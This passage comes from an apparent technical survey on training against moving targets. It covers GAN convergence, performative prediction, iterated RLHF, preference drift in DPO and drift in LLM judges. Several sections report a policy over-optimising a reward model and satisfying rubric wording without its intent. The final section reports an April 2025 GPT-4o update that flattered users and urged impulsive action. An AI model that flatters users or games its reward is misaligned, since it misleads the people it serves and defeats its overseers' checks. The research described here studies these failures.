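| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Classic | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic | R1 only | Diverged | – |
| Classic | R1 only | Diverged | – |

R1 by itself satisfies the theorem's conditions, but training with it diverged early, and for the relativistic loss no penalty strength from 0.1 to 100 prevented this. At the start of training, the generated images look nothing like the real ones, so a penalty on real images hardly restrains the discriminator's slope on generated ones, and that slope explodes. The table also shows that instability and mode collapse are separate problems, since the classic loss with both penalties trained stably but still missed 307 combinations.

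With both penalties and a modern network design, their GAN scored 2.75 on images of faces, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a standard model. The score measures distance from real images, so lower is better. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) has since used the method to generate images of embryos.

### A game without a satisfactory outcome

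All the proofs above need either a special kind of game or a starting point near the solution. *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) proved that no reasonable algorithm is guaranteed to converge without such conditions. Letcher calls an algorithm reasonable if it stops only at critical points, where each player's slope in that player's own parameters is zero. With suitable settings, it must also almost never converge to a strict maximum, where every player could do better by moving in any direction.

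The proof consists of a single game with two parameters:

L₁ = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + xy + ¼(y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²))

L₂ = y⁶/6 − y²/2 − xy − ¼(y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²))

Both losses are smooth and bounded below, and both rise to infinity in every direction. A single loss with these properties would have a lowest point, and gradient descent with a small enough step would converge to a critical point. Here the two losses have their lowest points in different places. At the lowest point of L₁, the second player can still lower its own loss, so it keeps moving. The game's only critical point is (0, 0), which is a strict maximum.

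Every outcome for an algorithm in this game is therefore bad. It can converge to the maximum or stop where some player still has a slope to follow, neither of which is reasonable. Otherwise, its losses grow to infinity for both players or it keeps moving forever within a bounded region. Adding a minimum to the game doesn't help much. Letcher shows that the region of starting points that lead to the minimum can be so small that a random starting point almost always falls outside it.

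A second game, this time zero-sum, defeats the methods that work on f = xy:

L₁ = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4, L₂ = −L₁.

For plain gradient descent with infinitely small steps, half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴. This rate is positive within a distance of 1, except at the origin, and negative beyond a distance of √2. The players therefore end up in the ring between these distances, and they never settle because it contains no critical point.

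Letcher proves that, for small enough steps and almost every starting point, the extragradient and optimistic methods, symplectic gradient adjustment and several others also stay bounded without converging. In f = xy, these methods only have to overcome an outward drift of order η² per step, but near the origin of Letcher's game the drift is of order η, which is far stronger when η is small.

In these two games, therefore, no quantity can measure progress the way the loss does in ordinary gradient descent. Such a measure would be a continuous function, bounded below, that falls at every step until the algorithm stops. Letcher proves that neither game has such a function for any reasonable algorithm whose parameters stay bounded. Engineers also notice the lack of a progress measure in GANs, where neither network's loss is a useful guide to image quality, as Letcher and colleagues observed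 in 2019.

Letcher leaves open whether GANs and other large games behave like this, since they may have good solutions that attract training from a wide region. The 2025 proof by Huang and colleagues doesn't answer this question, because it doesn't give the size of the region from which training converges.

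## Data that respond to the model, from 2020

In a GAN, engineers know the opponent's loss and can compute its gradient. Most deployed models interact with people instead, and nobody has a formula for how people will react. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A navigation app that predicts a fast journey attracts drivers to the route, and the extra traffic slows the journey. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), first presented in 2020, calls such predictions performative because they influence the outcomes being predicted.

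Their framework replaces the fixed data distribution with a distribution map 𝒟, where 𝒟(θ) is the distribution of the data people produce once model θ is in use. The map never changes, so deploying the same model twice leads to the same distribution. But every change to the model shifts the data, and the learner can find out about 𝒟(θ) only by deploying θ and observing the data that result.

### Stable and optimal models

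Companies usually deal with shifting data by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the latest data, deploying it, and repeating. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the first model's deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it minimises the performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that its own deployment produces.

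These can be different models. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a feature X is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts that an event will happen with probability ½ + θX. With one choice of numbers, the true probability is ½ + 0.1X + 0.3θX, so the prediction is partly self-fulfilling. The loss is the squared error.

| Model | θ | Prediction for X = 1 | True probability | Performative risk |
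|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

The stable model is accurate. The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated, which makes them somewhat less accurate but pushes people towards more predictable outcomes. If engineers retrained the optimal model on its own data, θ would fall to 0.175, then to 0.1525, and so on down to 0.143. Each new model would fit its training data better than the previous model does, yet the performative risk would rise every time.

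### One formula, three outcomes

Suppose the loss is ½(θ − z)² and all the data sit at a single point,

z = a + εθ.

The number ε is the distance the data move when θ moves by 1. It is positive for self-fulfilling predictions and negative for self-defeating ones. Repeated gradient descent deploys a model, takes one gradient step on the resulting data, and deploys again. A step moves θ by η times the gap between the data and the model, and the data then move by ε times as much. Each step therefore multiplies the gap by

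1 + η(ε − 1).

With a = 1, η = 0.1 and a start at θ = 0, the gap is 1 at first and the loss is 0.5:

| ε | Loss after the step, same data | Loss after the data respond | Gap after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.451 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.551 | 2.65 |
| −21 | 0.405 | 0.720 | 38.3 |

Every step lowers the loss on the current data by 19%, as the descent lemma guarantees. At ε = 0.5 the data move half as far as the model, so the model catches up and the loss falls steadily. At ε = 1.5 the data move further than the model, so the loss on the next data is 10% higher than before the step. The two-state example from reinforcement learning has the same arithmetic, with 2γ in place of ε. At ε = −21 the data move in the opposite direction, past the model, so the gap between model and data changes sign at every step and grows by 20%.

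Smaller steps stop the swinging at ε = −21. The model converges for any η below 2/22, or about 0.091, and at η = 0.05 each step shrinks the gap tenfold. But no step size makes the model converge at ε = 1.5, because a smaller η reduces the step's progress and the data's response by the same factor. The gap doubles in 15 steps at η = 0.1 and in 139 steps at η = 0.01.

All three cases have a stable model at θ = a/(1 − ε). When ε = 1.5 and a = 1, the stable model is θ = −2 and has zero loss, but gradient descent moves away from it unless θ starts at exactly −2.

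### When retraining converges

Fitting the latest data completely means taking η = 1 in this example, which multiplies the gap by ε each time, so retraining converges only if ε is between −1 and 1. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) has a travel-time example in which ε is negative. Suppose rain would add 10 minutes to a journey, but each extra minute the app predicts keeps enough drivers away to save half a minute. If the app always predicts the last delay it saw on a rainy day, it predicts 10 minutes, then 5, 7.5 and 6.25, and converges to 6.67, which matches the actual delay.

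The general theorem requires a measure of how strongly the data respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by some distance moves the data distribution by at most ε times that distance. In their simulation of credit scoring, loan applicants change features such as their number of open credit lines to look less risky. Each applicant shifts these features by ε times the model's weights, and ε is larger when the changes are easier to make.

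Let μ be the strong convexity constant of the loss, and let β limit how much the gradient changes when either the parameters or the data move by one unit. If

εβ/μ < 1,

there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/μ.

The proof compares two deployed models, θ and θ′. Retraining after θ′ produces a new model at which the gradient, averaged over the data from θ′, is zero. Averaged over the data from θ, the gradient at this same point has a length of at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖, because the two sets of data are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart. On a strongly convex loss, a point with a gradient of length g is at most g/μ from the minimiser. So the two retrained models are at most (εβ/μ)‖θ − θ′‖ apart, which is closer together than θ and θ′ were. A map that always brings points closer by a fixed factor has exactly one fixed point, and repeating it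 leads there from anywhere. (If the parameters have limits, the argument needs a small adjustment.)

The last step divides by μ, so it fails for a loss without curvature. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and data at y = εθ. If θ is positive, so is y, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Retraining moves θ there, which makes y negative and moves the minimum to θ = 1. Retraining alternates between these two values forever, even if ε is a millionth, because the loss is a straight line in θ and any nonzero slope puts its minimum at one end. Strong convexity only makes training faster on a fixed loss, but here retraining may never settle without it.

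The threshold is exact in the worst case. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, constructed a problem in which retraining converges no faster than the theorem guarantees. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that repeated gradient descent also converges whenever εβ/μ is below 1, with a suitable step size. When εβ/μ is 1 or more, it fails on some problems whatever the step sizes. It can still converge on other problems above the threshold, as it did with small steps at ε = −21.

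Khorsandi and colleagues also retrained on a mixture of the two most recent data sets. In a related framework with a different measure of sensitivity, this mixing guarantees convergence up to a ratio of 1.155 instead of 1. In the one-formula example, it extends the range in which retraining converges from −1 < ε < 1 to −2 < ε < 1. Like smaller steps, older data dampen the swinging but don't stop the growth when ε is above 1.

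### Adding a penalty

A penalty on large parameters adds curvature and can make retraining converge for any ε. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses this for squared loss. With a penalty of ½δθ² in the one-formula example, each retraining multiplies the distance to the resting point by ε/(1 + δ), which is 0.75 for ε = 1.5 and δ = 1. But the penalty also moves the resting point from θ = −2, where the model has no error, to θ = 2, where the data are at 4 and the squared-error part of the loss is 2.

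The inaccurate model may still be the better one. In Hardt's example, a video platform shows a video more prominently if it predicts a long watch time, which lengthens the actual watch time. Suppose a is a video's quality compared with the average and θ is its predicted watch time on the same scale. The stable model for ε = 1.5 predicts θ = −2a, so it ranks the best videos last, and it is accurate only because hardly anyone then sees them. The penalised model predicts θ = 2a, which ranks the videos correctly even though the predicted watch times are wrong. Hardt proves that retraining with a suitable penalty recovers this ranking however strong the feedback is, provided that the feedback is equally strong for every video and that quality has some influence on watch time.

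If the response is exactly linear and has no noise, three successive models are enough to calculate ε and the stable model. In the example with the penalty, retraining from 0 gives 0.5 and then 0.875. The second change is 0.75 times the first, so ε is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, and the stable model without the penalty is −2. An engineer could deploy that model directly, but retraining it without the penalty would magnify any error.

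### A population with a threshold

The convergence theorem assumes that people respond gradually, but decisions often depend on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where a student's chance of graduating jumps at a cutoff in the predicted score because students below it get extra help.

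The smallest example, from Perdomo and colleagues, has one parameter θ between 0 and 1 and the loss (z − θ)², where z is a data point. Every data point is 1 if θ is below ½, and 0 otherwise. Retraining repeatedly from θ = 0 gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Each model fits the data it was trained on perfectly but has the largest possible loss on the data it produces. No model is stable, because models below ½ produce data best fit by θ = 1, and all others produce data best fit by θ = 0.

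Gradient steps that move the model only part of the way to the latest data also end in a cycle, but a narrower one:

| Share of the distance covered per step | Models in the cycle | Loss on the next data |
|---|---|---|
| All (retraining) | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| A tenth | 0.474 and 0.526 | 0.277 |
| A hundredth | 0.4975 and 0.5025 | 0.2525 |

The lowest performative risk is 0.25, at θ = ½. The narrower cycles have the same shape as those of the two evaluators who take turns, but they are half as large, and here the model itself triggers each switch.

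Retraining on all the data collected so far also gets close to the optimal model, even though that model is not stable. Starting from 0, the successive models are 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3/7 and so on, which approach ½.

### Finding one stable model can be intractable

If the data respond gradually, the loss is convex and the parameters are bounded, a stable model exists however strong the response is. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one is PPAD-complete once εβ/μ is slightly above 1. PPAD, short for "polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs", is a class of search problems that always have a solution. The proof that a solution exists follows a path to its end, but the path can be exponentially long. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast algorithm for any one of them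 would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD. They include finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, and computer scientists doubt that a fast algorithm for that exists.

The result holds for squared loss and data that depend linearly on the model. This is the setting of the one-formula example, but with many parameters, each between 0 and 1. Finding a model that is stable to within 0.001 is already hard at a ratio of 1.07. Without limits on the parameters, finding a stable model would only require solving a system of linear equations. The limits mean that some parameters of the stable model may be exactly 0 or 1, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

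Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that some problems require exponentially many rounds of retraining, even with unlimited computing power. In their construction, people respond to the model so that retraining turns θ into (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ), where T is a function whose fixed points are hard to find. A stable model is a fixed point of T, and each round gives only one value of T. A small λ keeps the ratio close to 1. A fast algorithm does exist when the ratio exceeds 1 by at most the order of the fourth power of the required accuracy.

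### Stable mixtures

Farina and Perdomo avoided both obstacles by allowing a mixture of models. For each prediction, the system draws a model at random from the mixture, and the person concerned responds to that model. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the resulting data. They proved that for any algorithm with sublinear regret, an equal mixture of all the models it deployed is stable, no matter how people respond.

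The proof builds on the regret bounds. At step t, the algorithm deploys θ_t and observes a data point z_t drawn from 𝒟(θ_t). A population that reacts to the model is a special case of the adversary that these bounds allow for. For every fixed model θ′, therefore,

Σ ℓ(z_t; θ_t) ≤ Σ ℓ(z_t; θ′) + Regret.

Both sums use data that the learner's own models produced. This is a weakness of regret as a measure of performance, but stability is defined by the same comparison. The only difference is that regret uses the observed points z_t, while stability uses averages over 𝒟(θ_t). Each point is a fresh draw from 𝒟(θ_t), so the resulting difference in loss is zero on average at every step, whatever happened before. Dividing by the number of steps T shows that, on average over these draws, the mixture is stable to within Regret/T.

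Online gradient descent on convex losses has Regret/T of at most 1.5/√T when gradients and distances are at most 1. After 10,000 deployments, that bound is 0.015. In the threshold example, an equal mixture of 0.474 and 0.526 produces ones and zeros equally often. The best single model on those data is ½, with a loss of 0.25. The mixture's loss is about 0.027 higher, so it is stable to within 0.027. An equal mixture of 0 and 1 has a loss of 1 on the same data and is far from stable. Sublinear regret therefore matters, and retraining on only the latest data doesn't achieve it.

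The theorem also covers data that depend on the whole history of models, such as the taste of listeners who have heard a music service's recommendations for years, or the standards of evaluators used to a model's answers. For such data, it guarantees only that no single model would have done better on the data from the whole run. When several companies' models affect the same people, the theorem requires only that each company use an algorithm with sublinear regret. An earlier theorem for this setting required the squares of all the companies' ratios to add up to less than 1, so it did not cover even four companies with a ratio of 0.5 each.

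### Fewer deployments

Reaching an accuracy of 0.001 with the bound above would take 2.25 million deployments, while a large platform might manage a few dozen a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number to about d·log(1/accuracy), where d is the number of parameters. For ten parameters this is about 70, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Their algorithm uses the average gradient from each deployment to rule out part of the remaining parameter space, and at the end it calculates a weight for each deployed model. No algorithm can do much better at high accuracy, so a network with billions of parameters would still need billions of deployments.

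The same paper gives a short proof that stable mixtures exist, based on a game between a player who picks a mixture and a challenger who picks a single model. If the first player knew the challenger's model first, copying it would guarantee a tie. For convex losses, the order of moves makes no difference, by the minimax theorem, so the first player can choose one mixture that comes as close as desired to a tie against every model the challenger might pick.

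The theory of mixtures requires a convex loss, so it doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are generally not convex. For example, suppose the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², with θ between 0 and 1, and the data z copy the model θ. Every model then has a loss of 1 on its own data, but on the data from any mixture of models, either θ = 0 or θ = 1 would have had an average loss of at most ¾.

Farina and Perdomo also show when a mixture can be replaced by its average. If εβ/μ is at most 1, the average of the models in a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture is itself a stable model. This holds even at exactly 1, where retraining can fail. In the threshold example, by contrast, the average of 0.474 and 0.526 is ½, which is not stable because all the data then move to 0.

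### Stability without a low loss

A stable mixture can still predict badly. In the one-formula example with ε = 1.5, a = 1 and θ limited to between −10 and 10, gradient descent starting from 0 with η = 0.1 reaches the upper limit in 37 steps and stays there. The data are then at 16. The best allowed model for them is θ = 10, so it is stable, but its loss is 18, the highest performative risk of any model in the range. The model at −2 is also stable and has zero loss. Average regret still goes to zero during this run, because every fixed alternative does at least as badly on data near 16.

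Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are at most 2ℓε/μ apart, where ℓ limits how fast the loss changes as the data move, so a stable model is close to optimal when people respond weakly. In this example the bound is 78, which is uninformative because the whole range is only 20 wide.

The guarantee also does not apply to the last model of a run. In the threshold example, a company that stopped at 0.474 and used only that model would see only ones, and would want to retrain immediately. To keep the guarantee, it would have to keep drawing models at random, so two identical loan applicants might get different scores.

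Finding the optimal model directly is harder, because it requires knowing how the data would respond to models that have not been deployed. One method deploys two slightly different models, each to half of the population, and estimates the slope of the performative risk from the difference in their losses. But the performative risk can be nonconvex even if the loss is strongly convex and εβ/μ is below 1. In the biased-coin example, it curves downward once ε exceeds ½, so the best θ is at an end of the allowed range.

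### When the world also moves by itself

Seasons, prices and laws change the data as well. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data at step t as a blend,

𝒟_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)𝒟(θ) + α_tP_t,

where P_t is a distribution that the model doesn't affect and α_t is its share. With a constant share α, retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − α)εβ/μ. If half of the data ignore the model, the response of the other half can be twice as strong before the guarantee fails.

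However, the stable model now moves, and feedback magnifies the movement. Suppose half of the data in the one-formula example sit at 1 + 1.5θ and the other half at b, which drifts by 0.01 per step. The stable model is 2 + 2b, so it moves by 0.02 per step. With η = 0.1, gradient descent closes only 2.5% of the distance to it per step, and the model eventually trails it by 0.8. The lag would be 0.1 if all the data sat at b, so feedback too weak to cause divergence can still make the lag eight times larger.

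Lee and Zrnic prove that the total excess loss of retraining over the moving stable models is at most a constant times the initial distance plus the path length of those models. They tested retraining on credit records of 30,000 people, with simulated responses to the model. When the outside component of the data jumped at random every round, retraining did better if that component's share shrank quickly. When the outside component stayed fixed, retraining did better if its share remained large, because it then kept the data steady.

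Fresh human text can stabilize language models that train partly on the output of earlier models. In Hardt's analysis, if a share λ of each new training set comes from the previous model and the rest from people, each round multiplies the difference between the model's predictions and the human distribution by λ. With 90% generated text, 35% of the initial error remains after ten rounds. If the developers also keep all the old data and add the same amounts of generated and human text each round, the error after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−0.1), so each halving multiplies the number of rounds by about a thousand. The analysis assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so it leaves out the errors from training on a finite sample of generated text.

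## Evaluators whose standards change, from 2022

Fresh human text teaches a language model how people write, but not which of two answers they would prefer. Companies usually teach these preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The training objective therefore depends on an evaluator that can change.

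Developers sometimes change the evaluator on purpose. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) credits Yuntao Bai and colleagues with being the first to repeat the whole RLHF process, in 2022. Bai's team collected new comparisons and retrained the reward model because it was unreliable for high-scoring answers.

### Learning from comparisons

Comparisons are useful when nobody can write down a formula for what users want. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a funny answer. Models are usually trained first to imitate good examples and then on comparisons.

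The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns comparisons into scores. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a reward R(x, y), and that people prefer y to another answer y′ with probability

σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% probability, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. This assumes that one number per answer can explain all the choices, but a group's majority choices may not fit any such numbers.

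The language model, or policy π, then trains to maximise the average of

R(x, y) − τ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where π_ref is the model from before this stage. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models, and τ sets how heavily it counts. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers the reward model learned from.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, set out the derivation. For the policy that maximises the penalised objective,

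R(x, y) = τ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + τ log Z(x),

where Z(x) depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so Z(x) cancels. If people preferred y to y′, the loss for that comparison is −log σ(h), with

h = τ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − τ log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)).

The loss on a finished set of comparisons is fixed, so gradient descent can lower it steadily. But if people have changed their minds since making the comparisons, a lower loss may mean a worse model.

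### Scores without a common zero

The cancellation that makes DPO possible also makes reward scores hard to compare. Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices, so preference data can't determine that constant. Two reward models trained on the same choices may therefore have different constants for every prompt.

Suppose an old and a new reward model score two answers to one prompt like this:

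| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Old reward model | 2 | 1 |
| New reward model | 5 | 4 |

Both reward models predict that 73% of people prefer A. If the policy switches from A to B just as the new reward model replaces the old one, its score rises from 2 to 4, even though both models rate B below A. The policy change contributes −1 and the drift contributes +3, but that 3 is only the difference between two arbitrary constants. Subtracting each reward model's overall average wouldn't solve the problem, because the constants can differ from prompt to prompt.

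The constants do cancel if a single evaluator scores the old and the new policy on the same prompts. When the old and new evaluators both prefer the new policy, it is safe to call it an improvement. When they disagree, the claim depends on the choice of a standard, like the fixed reference loss used for ordinary gradient descent. The policy improvement bounds from reinforcement learning don't help with this choice because they assume a single reward throughout.

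### Why the same answer gets a new score

At least four different changes can give an unchanged answer a new score. People's tastes may move, because of new information or social influence.

The company may also ask different people. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) mention in *PEARL* that in PRISM, a data set with 1,500 participants, the same answer can score 85 from one person and 40 from another. If half of a panel scored like the first person and half like the second, the average would be 62.5. If the stricter scorers then became three-quarters of the panel, the average would fall to about 51 without anyone changing their mind. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that the people who evaluate a finished model may differ from those whose choices trained the reward model.

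Retraining the reward model changes the scores even if the people and their tastes stay the same, because the model only estimates those tastes. The company may also rewrite the judging model's instructions or replace that model.

Old comparisons are still correct and worth keeping if only the reward model has changed, but if tastes have changed, they can train the policy toward outdated preferences.

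### Retraining while the standard stays fixed

A reward model learns from answers that earlier versions of the policy wrote. As training changes the policy, the reward model scores answers unlike any it learned from, and it will overrate some of them. Training then makes the overrated answers more common. This is over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while people would judge the answers to be getting worse.

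Wolf and colleagues tested how much retraining helps. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters and stayed fixed throughout, so it could also be used to evaluate the policy. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, the large model picked the better answer in each pair, and a new small reward model learned from these choices. The policy then trained against the new reward model for 6,000 steps. Most results come from eight random seeds, but one setting has only four.

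In the first round, the yardstick score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. With retraining and a restarted policy each round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results, especially at divergences between 50 and 200.

Pooling gave the fourth reward model about four times as much data as a single round. A mixture of old and new comparisons no larger than one round's data did only slightly better than the newest data alone, so having more data probably mattered more than mixing old with new. At the smaller model size, averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, but at 160 million parameters, combining their scores worked almost as well as pooling the data.

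The starting point of each round also mattered. The most robust choice was to restart the policy each round from the base model, which had only learned to imitate good answers, although this threw away whatever the policy had learned in earlier rounds. Policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from early over-optimisation, and their average yardstick score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Their answers had also become less varied, which left less to choose from. Starting partway between the old starting point and the latest policy led to steady gains, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

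Gains shrank after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four in every design. Over the rounds, the small reward models agreed better with the yardstick on average, but at high divergence the two distributions of scores still grew further apart. The experiment is evidence that small models with simulated raters can improve from round to round. It doesn't guarantee steady improvement, and within a round the yardstick score could still peak and then fall.

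### Giving old comparisons less weight

Pooling worked in that experiment because the large model would have made the same choices in every round. Son and colleagues study what happens when the choices change. Their method, non-stationary DPO, multiplies the loss of each comparison by a factor that shrinks with age:

Σ −γ^(T − t_i − 1) log σ(h_i).

Here t_i is the period when comparison i took place, T is the current period, h_i is the quantity h from DPO, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 periods.

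Suppose there are 100 periods with equal numbers of comparisons, and people reverse their preferences partway through:

| First period with the new preferences | Share of comparisons that are new | Share of the total weight, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

In the last row, ordinary DPO would estimate that only 20% of people prefer the answer everyone now prefers, so it would favour the wrong one. Discounting older comparisons raises the estimate to 65%. But the method still lags, because the new comparisons take about 14 periods to outweigh the old ones. A smaller γ shortens the lag but leaves fewer comparisons to average over, much as a larger step size does in tracking.

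To create sudden drift, Son and colleagues labelled 10,000 comparisons with one reward model up to a certain period and another after it. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and measured how often it ranked new pairs of answers according to current preferences. When the change was recent and affected most of the labels, the gap between ordinary and non-stationary DPO reached about 20 percentage points. When the two reward models disagreed on at most 70% of the comparisons, or when there was no drift, both methods did about equally well.

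In the test of gradual drift, the preferences shifted step by step from survey answers given in the United States to those given in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO ranked more than 60% of pairs correctly, against about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding each comparison's date to the prompt made little difference.

A further test, with sudden changes between helpfulness and safety, used a discount of 1 − log(100)/(100 − c), where c is the period of the change. That gives 0.91 for a change in period 50 and 0.77 for one in period 80. A company that doesn't know when its users changed their minds couldn't tune the discount this way, so it may get worse results. The reward model comparison and the survey test both used a fixed discount of 0.95.

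The theory covers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d parameters, apart from a normalising term. Let B be the total distance that the best parameters move over the whole period, and n the number of comparisons. Up to constants and logarithms, the trained policy's expected reward under current preferences falls short of the best policy's by at most

d·√B·n^(−1/4).

For a fixed B, sixteen times as many comparisons halve the bound. But if preferences drift at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to n and the bound gets worse with time. The bound goes to zero only if B grows more slowly than √n. The proof also requires enough comparisons from every period and a known limit on B.

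### Never updating, and forgetting too much

Freezing the reward model can be much worse than discounting too slowly. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy consider a system that picks one of several answers for each user. At time T₀, a fraction f of users completely reverse their rankings, so the best answer for each of them becomes the worst. If the system goes on picking the answers that its frozen reward model ranks highest, its total expected regret by time T is at least

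f·(T − T₀)·Δ,

where Δ is the average gap between the old favourite and the new one. If half the users reverse their rankings and the gap is 0.4, the system loses at least 2,000 over 10,000 interactions, or 0.2 per interaction for as long as it runs. In a test on PRISM with simulated drift, models that never updated scored 0.480, below the 0.537 of random choice.

The theorem is about choosing among given answers, but a complete reversal of preferences has a similar effect on gradient descent. Each answer's new reward is then a constant minus its old reward, so any update that raises the expected old reward lowers the expected new reward by the same amount. If training is guaranteed to steadily improve the frozen reward, it is also guaranteed to steadily lower the reward under people's current preferences.

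Most changes affect only some of a user's standards. A user who switches from wanting short answers to wanting long ones still wants them to be true. Discounting every old comparison also discards evidence that the user values accuracy, so the system has to learn this again. PEARL instead increases its uncertainty only about features of an answer for which its predictions have become surprisingly wrong. On PRISM, where it chose among answers from 21 language models, it scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate.

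### Criteria that change during grading

People may also revise their standards because of the outputs they are judging. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) gave nine software practitioners a tool that helped them write criteria for the outputs of a language model, which had to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. While grading, five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were.

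Another participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Consistent labels therefore don't prove that a person's standard has stayed the same.

Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They doubt that more time would end it, because the criteria depend on the outputs, and a new model produces new outputs. Their study had only nine participants and one task, so it can't show how common the effect is. Where it occurs, the model's outputs change the evaluator's standards, a form of performative feedback that acts through the scores instead of the data.

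### Rubrics and judges that train alongside the policy

Many training systems now use a rubric, a written list of criteria that a judging model applies to each answer. The reward is typically a weighted sum of the scores. In some systems the rubric changes during training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes one called EvoLM, in which a vague demand for mathematical accuracy became a requirement for the answer 144, derived from a perimeter of 48. A more specific criterion is harder to satisfy with empty phrases. But if the rubric and the policy are each trained on the other's output, errors in one can reinforce errors in the other.

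A criterion's meaning can drift in practice even if its text stays the same. Shan and Shao give three causes. A better policy makes different mistakes, so a criterion such as "factual accuracy" no longer separates the same kinds of answer. The policy may also learn to satisfy the wording without the intention behind it, or the judge that applies the criterion may be retrained. Only retraining the judge changes the score of a given answer, and so creates a drift term in the objective. The other two causes leave the objective unchanged but make it a worse guide to quality.

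Shan and Shao propose measuring a criterion's drift by rescoring a frozen set of answers and taking 1 minus the correlation between the current scores and the original ones. This can detect a retrained judge that ranks the answers differently. It would miss a judge that became more lenient by giving every answer an extra point, because adding a constant doesn't affect a correlation. The frozen answers also can't reveal mistakes or tricks that only the latest policy produces.

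Nobody has yet validated this measure, and Shan and Shao describe semantic drift as their own synthesis of the literature rather than an established finding. The evidence that changing criteria destabilise training is equally weak, and the late rise in loss that Margapuri and Teber recorded may have been sampling noise.

*Who Drifted* (2026) addresses the more practical problem of telling whether a change in scores comes from the judge or from the system under evaluation. The judge periodically rescores a set of answers whose human ratings are frozen. If the gap between its scores and the human ratings changes, the judge has drifted. Measuring the change in the gap also removes any constant difference between the two scales.

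The experiments used streams of 1,200 items, and the judge, the system, both or neither changed after the first 300. The monitoring cost about 64% as much as having a strong judge score every item. A version that cost 21% as much missed most of the declines in the system, so checking the judge is cheaper than checking the system. Commercial judging models can change without notice, so *EPC* (2026) recommends recording the judge's version and the date with every measurement.

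### A new mix of signals in April 2025

A company can change the standard without changing any individual evaluator. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

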